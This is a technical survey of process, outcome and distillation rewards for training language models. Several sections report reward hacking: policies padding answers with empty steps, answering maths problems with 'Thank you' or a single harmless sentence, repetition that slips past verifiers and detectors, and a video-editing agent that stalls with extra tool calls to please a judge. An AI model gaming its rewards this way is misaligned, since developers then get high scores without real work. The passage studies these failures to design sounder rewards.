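Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with the tree theorem. They consider a fixed dataset of attempts by some earlier policy, each with only a total score. From a set of candidate reward functions, their method picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to those totals, as measured by squared error. It then trains a policy on the inferred step rewards. With high probability, the error in the predicted reward of any policy π satisfies

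|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

- J(π) is the policy's true expected reward, and Ĵ(π) is its expected reward according to the inferred step rewards.
- H is the number of steps per attempt.
- C is the coverage coefficient: the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π reaches that state and takes that action and how often the earlier policy did.
- |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.
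- n is the number of scored attempts.
- The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

To keep the error fixed, n must grow in proportion to C and H³, where H is the number of steps. Learning from step rewards also requires coverage, so outcome feedback is no harder "up to polynomial factors" in H. Those factors can be large, since H³ is 8,000 for 20 steps and a billion for 1,000 steps. Jia and colleagues leave open how large they have to be.

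The theorem is surprising because errors at different steps can cancel. An inferred reward could be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another, and the total would still be right. A new policy might then combine the steps whose rewards are too high. The proof shows why this can't happen often. Suppose two routes lead into a junction and two lead out, and the data include all four combinations. For all four totals to be right, both routes in must have the same error, and both routes out must have the opposite error. Any route through the junction then has the right total, even if credit is divided wrongly between its two halves. The same argument applies at every state that the data cover well, and a new policy reaches poorly covered states at most C times as often as the old policy did.

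### Text has no junctions

The advantage of this result is that it measures coverage one step at a time. Suppose the earlier policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the state records only the step number. A policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often at each step as the earlier policy did, so C is 2. It produces one complete sequence about a million times as often as the earlier policy did, but the theorem doesn't require coverage of complete sequences.

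When a language model writes text, however, the state is everything written so far. Two different openings never lead to the same state, so there are no junctions. The last state and the last token together make up the whole answer, so C is at least the coverage ratio for whole answers. C also can't exceed that ratio, so the two are equal. In the 20-step problem, C rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in a discussion of token-level training and suggest robotics as a better fit, because a robot can reach the same position in many ways.

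The comparison between outcome and step feedback still holds for text, but learning can be impractical with either. If the dataset for the 20-step problem consists of random attempts, step marks reveal the correct last choice only when an attempt gets the first 19 right, which happens on average once in 524,288 attempts. Outcome marks reveal it only when all 20 choices are right, which happens once in 1,048,576. So with fixed data, step feedback only halves the number of attempts needed. The reduction in the opening example is much larger because the learner uses each correction to choose the next attempt, as reinforcement learning does when the updated policy generates new rollouts.

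### Learning while exploring

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect their own data. With only total scores, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one after a number of attempts that grows roughly as

C_cov · H³ / ε²

multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the functions that the learner uses to predict rewards and values. C_cov, the coverability, is the lowest coverage coefficient that any one distribution of data could achieve for all the policies under consideration. It is at most K if there are K policies, because an equal mixture includes each of them 1/K of the time. A learner choosing among a few promising approaches can therefore manage with outcome rewards. If every path through the 20-step tree is a possible policy, coverability is about a million.

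The algorithm has to estimate rewards and values together, because a learner that settles on step rewards first can get stuck. In one counterexample, the second step offers two actions, with total rewards of 0.40 and 0.39. A wrong reward function predicts 0.38 for the first action and 0.39 for the second. As long as the learner takes only the second action, every total it observes matches that prediction, so it may never try the first action, which is better.

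Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome and step feedback are not always equivalent. In a problem with two steps, the learner has to find a hidden direction v in d dimensions. It chooses a direction a from a list, and the average rewards are

first step: ⅓ · [max(0, a·v − b) + a·v + 1]

second step: ⅓ · [1 − a·v]

total: ⅔ + ⅓ · max(0, a·v − b)

The product a·v is 1 if the directions are the same and falls as they diverge. The learner can therefore use the second reward to judge how close its guess was, and the number of attempts it needs grows only as d². The terms that measure closeness cancel in the total. With b = ⅔ and a list of well-separated directions, every wrong guess earns an average of 0.67 and the right one earns 0.78. In 100 dimensions, the list can contain over 600 million directions, and a learner that sees only totals has to try them more or less one by one.

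Coverability is also exponential in this problem, so the two theorems are consistent. The example is artificial, since marks on reasoning steps don't normally cancel when added up. It mainly shows that step rewards can contain information that is missing from the total, however the learner divides that total among the steps.

### When successes say nothing about the steps

Outcome rewards can also fail when the learner succeeds half the time. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses parity, a task whose input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The answer is +1 if an even number of the values at certain hidden positions are −1, and −1 otherwise. A model can compute the answer in stages by multiplying the values at those positions in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on.

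The process reward scores each intermediate product based on what the model wrote at the previous stage, so a later step can earn a reward even after an earlier mistake. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with this reward, a simplified one-layer transformer can learn in a single update which positions to use at every stage. With a reward for the final answer only, the gradient barely depends on the hidden positions. Its variance across all possible targets is at most M/2ᵈ, where M limits how strongly the model's output responds to its weights.

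Training by gradients can't find the hidden positions from these rewards. A guess based on the wrong positions is right exactly half the time, even if only one position is missing, so finding almost all of the right positions earns no extra reward. The rewards do contain enough information, because a pass-or-fail mark on a two-valued answer reveals the right answer. A conventional algorithm could find the hidden positions from slightly more than d varied examples by solving a system of equations.

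In the proof, the transformer gets considerable help from a built-in mask that determines which earlier results each stage reads. Outcome rewards can do much better when the same skill works at every step.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task with two separate chains of n linked points in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The prompt lists the links in any order, then gives a starting point, and the model has to name the last point of the chain that contains it. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few links of the end, an outcome reward teaches a simple transformer to follow the links one by one. The training time grows as n², and the model can then solve longer problems. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with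 n.

Before training, the model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. On a long problem, nearly every attempt includes such a jump, so about half the answers are right, but rarely because of the steps that led to them. On a short problem, the model often reaches the end through good steps before it jumps, so the reward favours those steps. Following a link is the same operation everywhere, so what the model learns near the end of a chain also works at the beginning. Learning doesn't carry over this way in the 20-step tree, because knowing the right choice at one step doesn't help with the others.

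The theorem assumes that the model starts out more likely to move forward along a link than backward. Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of arithmetic equations of difficulty 1 to 15. The table gives accuracy on problems of difficulty 15 after training with outcome rewards.

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficulty 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mixture of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
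| Even mixture of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on difficulty 15 had stopped improving, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap. Training only on very simple problems did not work either, because the model failed to generalise to the hardest ones.

### What a developer can check

These theorems suggest two reasons for adding step feedback. One is that the starting model almost never succeeds, as in the 20-step tree. A developer can detect this from the pass rate and may be able to fix it with easier problems or example answers, as the experiments on coverage showed. The other is that success depends little on the quality of the steps. The pass rate doesn't reveal this, since it is close to 50 per cent for both parity and long chains. This problem is worst on tasks with few possible answers, because a model can often get them right by luck. A long proof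 that passes a proof checker is much better evidence that its steps were sound.

When neither problem applies, the theorems give no reason to expect an exponential gain from step rewards. Step rewards may still reduce noise and save computation.

### Which step rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

Step rewards can also change what the policy learns to do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave a way to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, adds to the reward at each step

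F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the additions over T steps telescope:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every answer starts from the same state s₀, the prompt. If finished answers have a potential Φ of 0, every answer's total reward changes by −Φ(s₀), so the best answer stays the best. This holds even if Φ is a poor estimate of progress, although a poor estimate can slow learning. The best answer may change if a model predicts each step's progress directly, because those predictions may not be differences of any single function.

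The exact progress rewards described earlier telescope in the same way, so they also leave the best answer unchanged.

Jia and colleagues prove the more general result that the advantage function of any policy μ works as a process reward. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected future reward if μ takes over after action a in state s. The advantage is Q(s, a) minus the value of state s under μ. For any policy π,

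expected total of μ's advantages under π = J(π) − J(μ)

Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximises the left side also maximises the true reward. This holds for tasks in which an action, such as an agent's call to an external tool, can have several random outcomes. But it applies only to the best policy, and a poor choice of μ can make the advantages too small to be useful.

Using the Q-function itself as the reward can produce the wrong policy. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the first action leads to room B or room C. The second action earns 1 or 0 in room B, and ⅔ or ½ in room C. The policy μ goes to room B and takes the action worth 0. In room C, it would take the action worth ½.

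| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, better action | ⅔ | ½ + ⅔ = 1⅙ | ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ |
| C, worse action | ½ | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + 0 = ½ |

Summing the Q-values favours room C, where a policy can earn at most ⅔, because the sum includes the same expected reward twice, once on entering the room and again on collecting the reward. The advantages add up to exactly the true rewards because J(μ) is 0 here.

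VPPO's reward for good openings isn't potential-based either, because a failed answer keeps the 0.5 it received for a correct opening. Suppose one approach to a problem succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise goes wrong at the first step, while another always starts correctly but always fails. The first receives an average reward of 0.4 and the second receives 0.5, so the reward favours the second. Potential-based shaping would avoid this by subtracting the credit for the opening before the end of a failed answer.

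## Why have process rewards been hard to train on, and what has helped?

DeepSeek trained R1 without process reward models (PRMs). It used no trained reward model for reasoning tasks, whether for outcomes or for steps, because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the pipeline. DeepSeek had tried PRMs and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It said that general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps and that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. It still considered PRMs good at choosing among finished answers, and it did not rule out that they could work in training.

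Later experiments mostly support DeepSeek's conclusions. Policies trained on step scores alone have repeatedly learned to get high scores without solving the problems. Results improve when developers cap the reward an answer can get from its steps and give priority to a verifier's score, but the gains over an outcome reward have usually been a few points.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

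In standard reinforcement learning, the policy maximises the sum of its rewards. Suppose a PRM scores each step from 0 to 1. A correct solution with five steps at 1.0 gets a total of 5, while a padded answer with twenty steps at 0.9 gets 18, even if it never reaches a result. Adding a verifier may not be enough to reverse the order. If a right answer earned 5 extra points, the correct solution would have 10, which is still less than 18.

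Averaging the step scores still rewards the policy for lengthening a flawed solution, though not a perfect one. For example, a solution with four steps scored 1.0 and one mistaken step scored 0.2 averages 0.84. Adding fifteen harmless steps scored 0.95 raises the average to 0.92. In the VPPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding averaged scores to an outcome reward also lowered accuracy.

Most process reward models (PRMs) predict whether a step is correct, so every extra step adds another positive number to the total reward. Exact progress rewards avoid this problem because their intermediate values cancel when added up.

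### Clipping the scores or taking differences

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented early on how a policy can pad its answers with empty steps to earn more reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using a reward for correct answers plus the scores a process reward model (PRM) gave each step. The policy began to write short steps such as "Understand pattern", which named a task without carrying it out, and later wrote steps consisting of one word or an emoji. One answer to a question about the tenth term of a sequence earned a total of 146 this way. The PRM scored some of the padding low, giving the step "nothing" only 0.13, but even that was more than the policy would have earned by stopping.

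Gao and colleagues tried two ways of bounding the total:

Clip: reward for step k = min(scoreₖ − η, 0)

Delta: reward for step k = scoreₖ − scoreₖ₊₁

The developer chooses the threshold η. If it is 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of zero and a step that scores 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.6. The padded answer and the correct one in the example then both get zero for their steps, so only the verifier's mark separates them. Extra steps can't add reward but can add penalties, so Clip slightly favors answers with fewer steps.

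Delta treats the last two steps of an answer differently. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the verifier already judges the result. If the first three of four steps score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the rewards are 0.10, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. They add up to 0.90, the first step's score, and the total would be the same however many steps followed. From the second step onwards they add up to 0.80, that step's own score. PPO therefore credits each step with its own score and the final result, and later padding can't raise either. Delta subtracts the next step's score, whereas a progress reward subtracts the previous step's, so Delta is not potential-based shaping, and a policy can still gain a little by opening with a step that the PRM scores highly.

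The table gives accuracy on MATH when the model always picks its most probable token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Verifier alone | 30.6% |
| Verifier and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Verifier and raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Verifier and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Verifier and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Verifier and step scores with both | 31.4% |

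Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell from 29.7 per cent after two passes through the data to 12.4 per cent after five.

Clip and Delta prevented a collapse, but together they beat the verifier alone by less than a point, or 1.2 points when the model sampled its answers at random. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the bounded step scores improved on the verifier in nearly every case. The outcome reward model added nothing, presumably because it estimated what the verifier already measured more accurately.

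### Letting the worst step set the score

One fatal mistake makes a solution wrong, however good the other steps are. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame most PRM hacking on adding up scores, and propose using the minimum instead. In their method, PURE, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 if t > w

where r₁ to rₙ are the step scores and w is the worst step. Existing training code adds rewards up, so PURE reweights the scores first and leaves the rest of the code alone:

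r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The experiments set T to 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. Five steps scored at 1.0 now add up to 1.0, and twenty steps scored at 0.9 add up to 0.9, so the correct solution gets the higher total.

The PRM in these experiments can give negative scores to wrong steps. Suppose it scores a four-step answer as follows. The last two columns show each step's credit before training subtracts a baseline.

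| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2. Plans a solution | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3. Makes a mistake | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. Continues from the mistake | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

With the sum, the restatement gets the most credit, and even the mistake gets slightly positive credit because a good-looking step follows it. With the minimum, everything up to the mistake gets −0.6, including the correct opening. An outcome reward would also penalise the opening, but VPPO would not.

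Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. The combined reward used step scores on every problem and a verifier on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Verifier only | Step scores only (minimum) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
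| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Runs with step scores matched the verifier run's accuracy on MATH in about 30 per cent as many training steps. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30 per cent, well below the model's starting accuracy.

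The 53.3 per cent depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, on which the combined reward scored 82.5 per cent and the other two scored 60. Without AMC23, the combined reward's lead over the verifier on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.6. The lead without AMC23 is larger on the other two models, at about 3.5 points each. All these figures come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they don't show any later collapse. The 30 per cent counts only training steps, not the work of training the PRM and running it on every rollout. PRM800K also contains labelled solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, so the PRM had probably learned from solutions to most of the problems in the training set. The run that used step scores only therefore probably still relied indirectly on checked answers.

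The project's published training notes, *Logs of PURE*, weaken the case against summing step scores. When the verifier had answers to all 8,000 problems, training on the sum was stable and reached an average accuracy of 51.2 per cent, compared with 50.9 for the minimum. The collapse therefore depended on how few answers the verifier could check as well as on the summing. The notes also make it doubtful that verifying one-tenth of the problems is special. Training on the minimum gave an average accuracy of 48.3 per cent with 80 verified problems, 53.3 with 800 and 50.9 with 8,000. There is no obvious reason why verifying more answers should lower accuracy, and differences of two or three points between single runs may be noise.

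### How policies exploited the step scores

When Cheng and colleagues trained a policy on the sum of its step rewards, it learned to write the opening analysis of a problem and leave out the attempt to solve it. The analysis steps rarely contain errors, so they score well, while steps that attempt the solution risk a low score.

Another baseline led the policy to write its answers as a single enormous step, which left the PRM with nothing else to score. The program subtracted the average step score of the other rollouts once for every step. If the average is 0.2, an answer that earns 1.0 in one step ends up with 0.8, while an answer that earns the same total over five steps ends up with 0. PURE avoids this by spreading the baseline over tokens, using the maximum answer length.

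Even with the minimum, every run that relied only on step scores eventually failed. In one run, the step scores rose at training step 270 while the verifier's marks, which were recorded but not used, fell sharply. The policy had learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, whether or not anything follows. "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, so it got a high score. Verifying a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this, because an empty answer always fails verification.

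Verifiers did not prevent every collapse. In a run with doubled step scores, the verifier accepted some long, repetitive answers because they ended with the right result. The policy was repeating itself on most problems within five updates of the first such answers, and accuracy had crashed. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward from answers flagged by a repetition detector, but the policy began producing kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

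### High scores with almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would expose the weaknesses of a process reward model (PRM). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, with step scores as the only reward. They report step scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 per cent, though the two PRMs they tried failed in different ways.

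Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so the reward was the score it gave the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. The answers became more elaborate, but almost all were still wrong. To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy answer unseen problems from AIME 2025, then reworded its answers without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43 per cent of the gain. The other 57 per cent remained, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, since the policy still got almost every problem wrong.

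The other process reward model (PRM), from Qwen, identifies the first error in a solution, so the reward was the lowest score it gave any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

A model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly ever solves an AIME problem, so this experiment produced almost no correct solutions for any reward to reinforce, and the model would probably have learned very little from a verifier too. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about policies that already solve a fair share of their problems, but much better evidence about the PRMs, because no policy should be able to get the maximum score with an empty sentence. In a separate test on existing solutions, deleting the question lowered the Qwen PRM's average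 score by only 0.07.

The perfect score for an empty sentence matches what Cheng and colleagues saw at training step 270. Scoring an answer by its lowest-scoring step removes the reward for padding, but an additional step can then only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the safest answer is one harmless step. Cheng and colleagues' larger policies, which already solved a good share of their problems, took longer to learn to answer this way.

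Taking the minimum did resist another kind of attack. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions when added to them. The strings raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but lowered the Qwen PRM's from 0.66 to 0.44. They left the faulty steps in place, so the worst step still set the score. A PRM that withstands added text can still fail as a training reward, because reinforcement learning could remove the faulty steps along with the rest of the solution.

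### Why good judges of answers make poor rewards

Cheng and colleagues' PRM was good at choosing among answers. With 1,024 answers per problem, it raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4 to 62.6 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for a majority vote. It also set a new best score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, by Liu and colleagues, also finds that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better.

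Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the kind of text the PRM learned from, whereas choosing among answers leaves the policy unchanged. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so a fixed reward model soon has to score text unlike anything in its training data. PRM800K consists of attempts to solve problems, so a PRM trained on it would have had little reason to learn that "Happy Birthday" is a bad answer. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) adds that most PRMs classify each step without considering how it depends on the others.

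PRIME keeps training the reward model on the policy's new answers, so a trick that produces wrong answers should soon stop earning a high score. But this training needs a verifier to mark the answers, so PRIME can't extend step rewards to problems without known answers.

### Using step scores only when every answer fails

With a verifier available, a developer can also restrict the PRM to the groups from which GRPO learns nothing. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and turn to step scores only when every answer is wrong. In those groups, the credit for step j is the sum of the scores from that step to the end:

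cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₙ

advantage of step j = (cⱼ − mean of all c in the group) / standard deviation of all c in the group

They trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, initially failed every attempt on 45.6 per cent of the MATH problems, and still did on 39.9 per cent after one pass of ordinary GRPO. The table shows this model's average accuracy over six benchmarks after training with different rewards.

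| Reward | Step scores in every group, no verifier | Step scores only in failed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores multiplied into one score per answer | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| A separate advantage for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8 per cent. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM and drops GRPO's divisions by answer length and the standard deviation, reached 26.6 per cent. Restricting the PRM to failed groups made far more difference than giving each step its own advantage, which added only 1.1 points once the restriction was in place.

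The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 42.0 per cent with GRPO and 43.6 per cent with VeriGate. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20 per cent for the smaller model and 12 per cent for the larger, but these are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. The larger model's rise from 6.7 to 10 per cent on AIME, one more problem out of 30, therefore counts as a gain of 50 per cent.

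They also prove that the advantages stay the same if every c in a group is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount, so a stylistic trick that raises every c equally has no effect. Padding, however, raises them unequally. At 0.9 per step, the opening of a twenty-step answer gets a credit of 18 and the opening of a five-step answer gets 4.5, so within a failed group the longer answer's opening still gets the higher advantage. Using these credits only in failed groups limits the damage, because the verifier provides the reward instead whenever at least one answer in the group is right.

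It is less clear whether the step scores helped the model solve problems it had been failing. On problems that still earned no reward after a pass of GRPO, the verifier's scores stayed close to zero with VeriGate too. However, the wrong answers from the model trained with VeriGate seemed less tailored to one particular PRM. They scored 0.20 on the PRM used in training and 0.14 on a different one, while wrong answers from a policy trained on multiplied step scores got 0.51 and 0.03.

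### Fading out a judge's scores

Long tasks for agents should be where step rewards help most. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on editing film trailers. Their agent, Qwen3.5-9B, inspected footage and used editing tools over many turns, each consisting of an action and the software's response. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged every turn, and the program averaged three of its verdicts. The finished edit received a separate outcome score, and the advantage of turn t was

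outcome advantage + λ · (judge's score − group mean at turn t) / group standard deviation at turn t

One run kept the weight λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30 and used only the outcome reward from then on. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on 81 tasks from unseen films. "Fine Cut" is the longest kind of task, in which the agent adds sound and transitions to a rough edit.

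| Training | All tasks | Fine Cut | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Judge's scores throughout | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Judge's scores faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

The agent trained with the judge's scores throughout looked at more footage and wrote more reasoning, which seemed to help at first. After update 30, the judge's scores kept rising while the outcome scores fell. The agent was making 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes, and often ran out of budget before delivering an edit.

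This failure does not fit the view that summing rewards across turns is the main cause of hacking. The program compared each turn only with the same turn in other rollouts, so there was no running total to inflate. The agent probably kept putting off a result because inspecting another clip scored better at any given turn than committing to one.

Fading out the judge preserved much of the early benefit. Nearly all the gain over the outcome reward came from Fine Cut; the average for the three shorter kinds of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the mix of good and bad turns. Before training, the judge rated 17 per cent of the turns in Fine Cut good and 36 per cent bad, so giving every turn in a run the same advantage credited or penalised many of them wrongly. In the shorter tasks, good turns greatly outnumbered bad ones.

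The schedule would be harder to set for a new task, because Zhao and colleagues chose it after seeing where the run with a constant weight went wrong. Each run also got the same number of updates, but not the same amount of computation. After training, the agent with the fading judge took 57 turns per task, compared with 45 for the agent trained only on outcomes, and the judge's verdicts required further computation. With the same amount of computation, the outcome-only agent might have had more updates and scored higher on Fine Cut. Among the methods that combine step scores with a verifier, PRIME has better evidence of efficiency, since it reached its baseline's training reward in about half the time.

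## Can a stronger model grade every token?

On-policy distillation gives every token its own reward. The policy, usually called the student, generates an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, computes the probability of each token in it. A token earns a positive reward if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did, and a negative reward if the teacher gives it a lower one. This is the densest reward in common use. Distillation can pass on a skill much faster than reinforcement learning can develop it, but the reward measures agreement with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong.

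### How the teacher scores a token

In ordinary distillation, the student imitates answers that the teacher wrote. It therefore practises only in situations the teacher gets into, and an early mistake of its own can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on. On-policy distillation avoids this because the teacher scores the student's own answers, mistakes included. The aim is to minimise the reverse KL divergence:

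KL(student ‖ teacher) = average over the student's answers of Σ [ log π_student(yₜ | earlier text) − log π_teacher(yₜ | earlier text) ], summed over the tokens yₜ

The reward for a token is its term in this sum with the sign reversed:

rₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | earlier text) − log π_student(yₜ | earlier text)

Suppose a student expands 5 − 2(x − 3) as 5 − 2x − 6, with the wrong sign before the 6. The last three tokens might score as follows.

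| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| − | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

GRPO would give all three tokens the same advantage. Here almost the entire penalty falls on the wrong sign, and the 6 receives almost none because it is the right number after either sign. The student gave a plus sign probability 0.40 and the teacher gave it 0.97, so sampling a plus sign would have earned a reward of +0.89. The average reward at this position is 0.6 × (−3.00) + 0.4 × 0.89 ≈ −1.44, which is the negative of the KL divergence there. The negated reward for a single sampled token is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate of the divergence.

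Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

The method needs little new code, because a program that already applies a KL penalty can use the teacher in place of the reference model. The teacher only has to read the student's answer, which takes much less compute than writing one, and it can score an answer before the student finishes it. Thinking Machines credits each token with only its own reward, because including the rewards of later tokens did not improve results.

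### The cost of copying and the cost of finding

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with reinforcement learning. Both runs used only mathematics and programming problems and started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on teacher-written answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
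| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every benchmark with a tenth of the computation. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of denser rewards, because the student learned from a stronger model, while the model trained by reinforcement learning had to develop its abilities without one.

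Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Both models started from the same weights, so the teacher's only advantage was what it had learned from the verifier. The teacher took 70 steps to reach its final performance, and the student matched that performance in fewer than 10. Thinking Machines reports that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computation. The saving in computation was larger because distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

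Thinking Machines attributes the difference to the number of bits in each rollout's feedback. However, the 50- to 100-fold saving compares the compute needed to copy a strategy with the compute needed to find one. The teacher had to exist first, so a developer starting from nothing would have to do the full reinforcement learning run and then the distillation. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search, in which the model finds better strategies by luck, and distillation as a shortcut to the last strategy found.

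Copying a teacher is still useful when the teacher already exists or can train several students. It can also restore lost skills. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85 to 79 per cent. Distillation from the original model then raised that score to 83 per cent and the score on questions about the documents from 36 to 41 per cent.

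A student trained on token scores also learns more than the answers to particular problems. In another experiment, a student trained on 5,120 rollouts of a single calculus problem roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. With a verifier's marks on one problem, a model would often just memorise the answer.

### Better first attempts, sometimes a narrower range

The evidence is mixed on whether distillation widens the range of problems a student model can solve. In the Qwen comparison, distillation raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent, a gain of one problem on the 30-problem exam. Reinforcement learning did not change the share.

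*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports the opposite for a weaker student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Training raised its accuracy on the same exam from 4.2 to 12.0 per cent with one attempt but lowered it from 70.0 to 53.3 per cent with 1,024 attempts. The trained model fell behind the original somewhere between 32 and 64 attempts.

Reverse KL tends to reduce the variety of a student's outputs. It penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but penalises it little for leaving out some of the approaches the teacher would use. The student also can't learn an approach that it never samples, which is equally true when the reward comes from a verifier. The blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, likewise saw the randomness of a student's choices fall much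 more sharply during distillation than during reinforcement learning.

### Is the reward "unhackable"?

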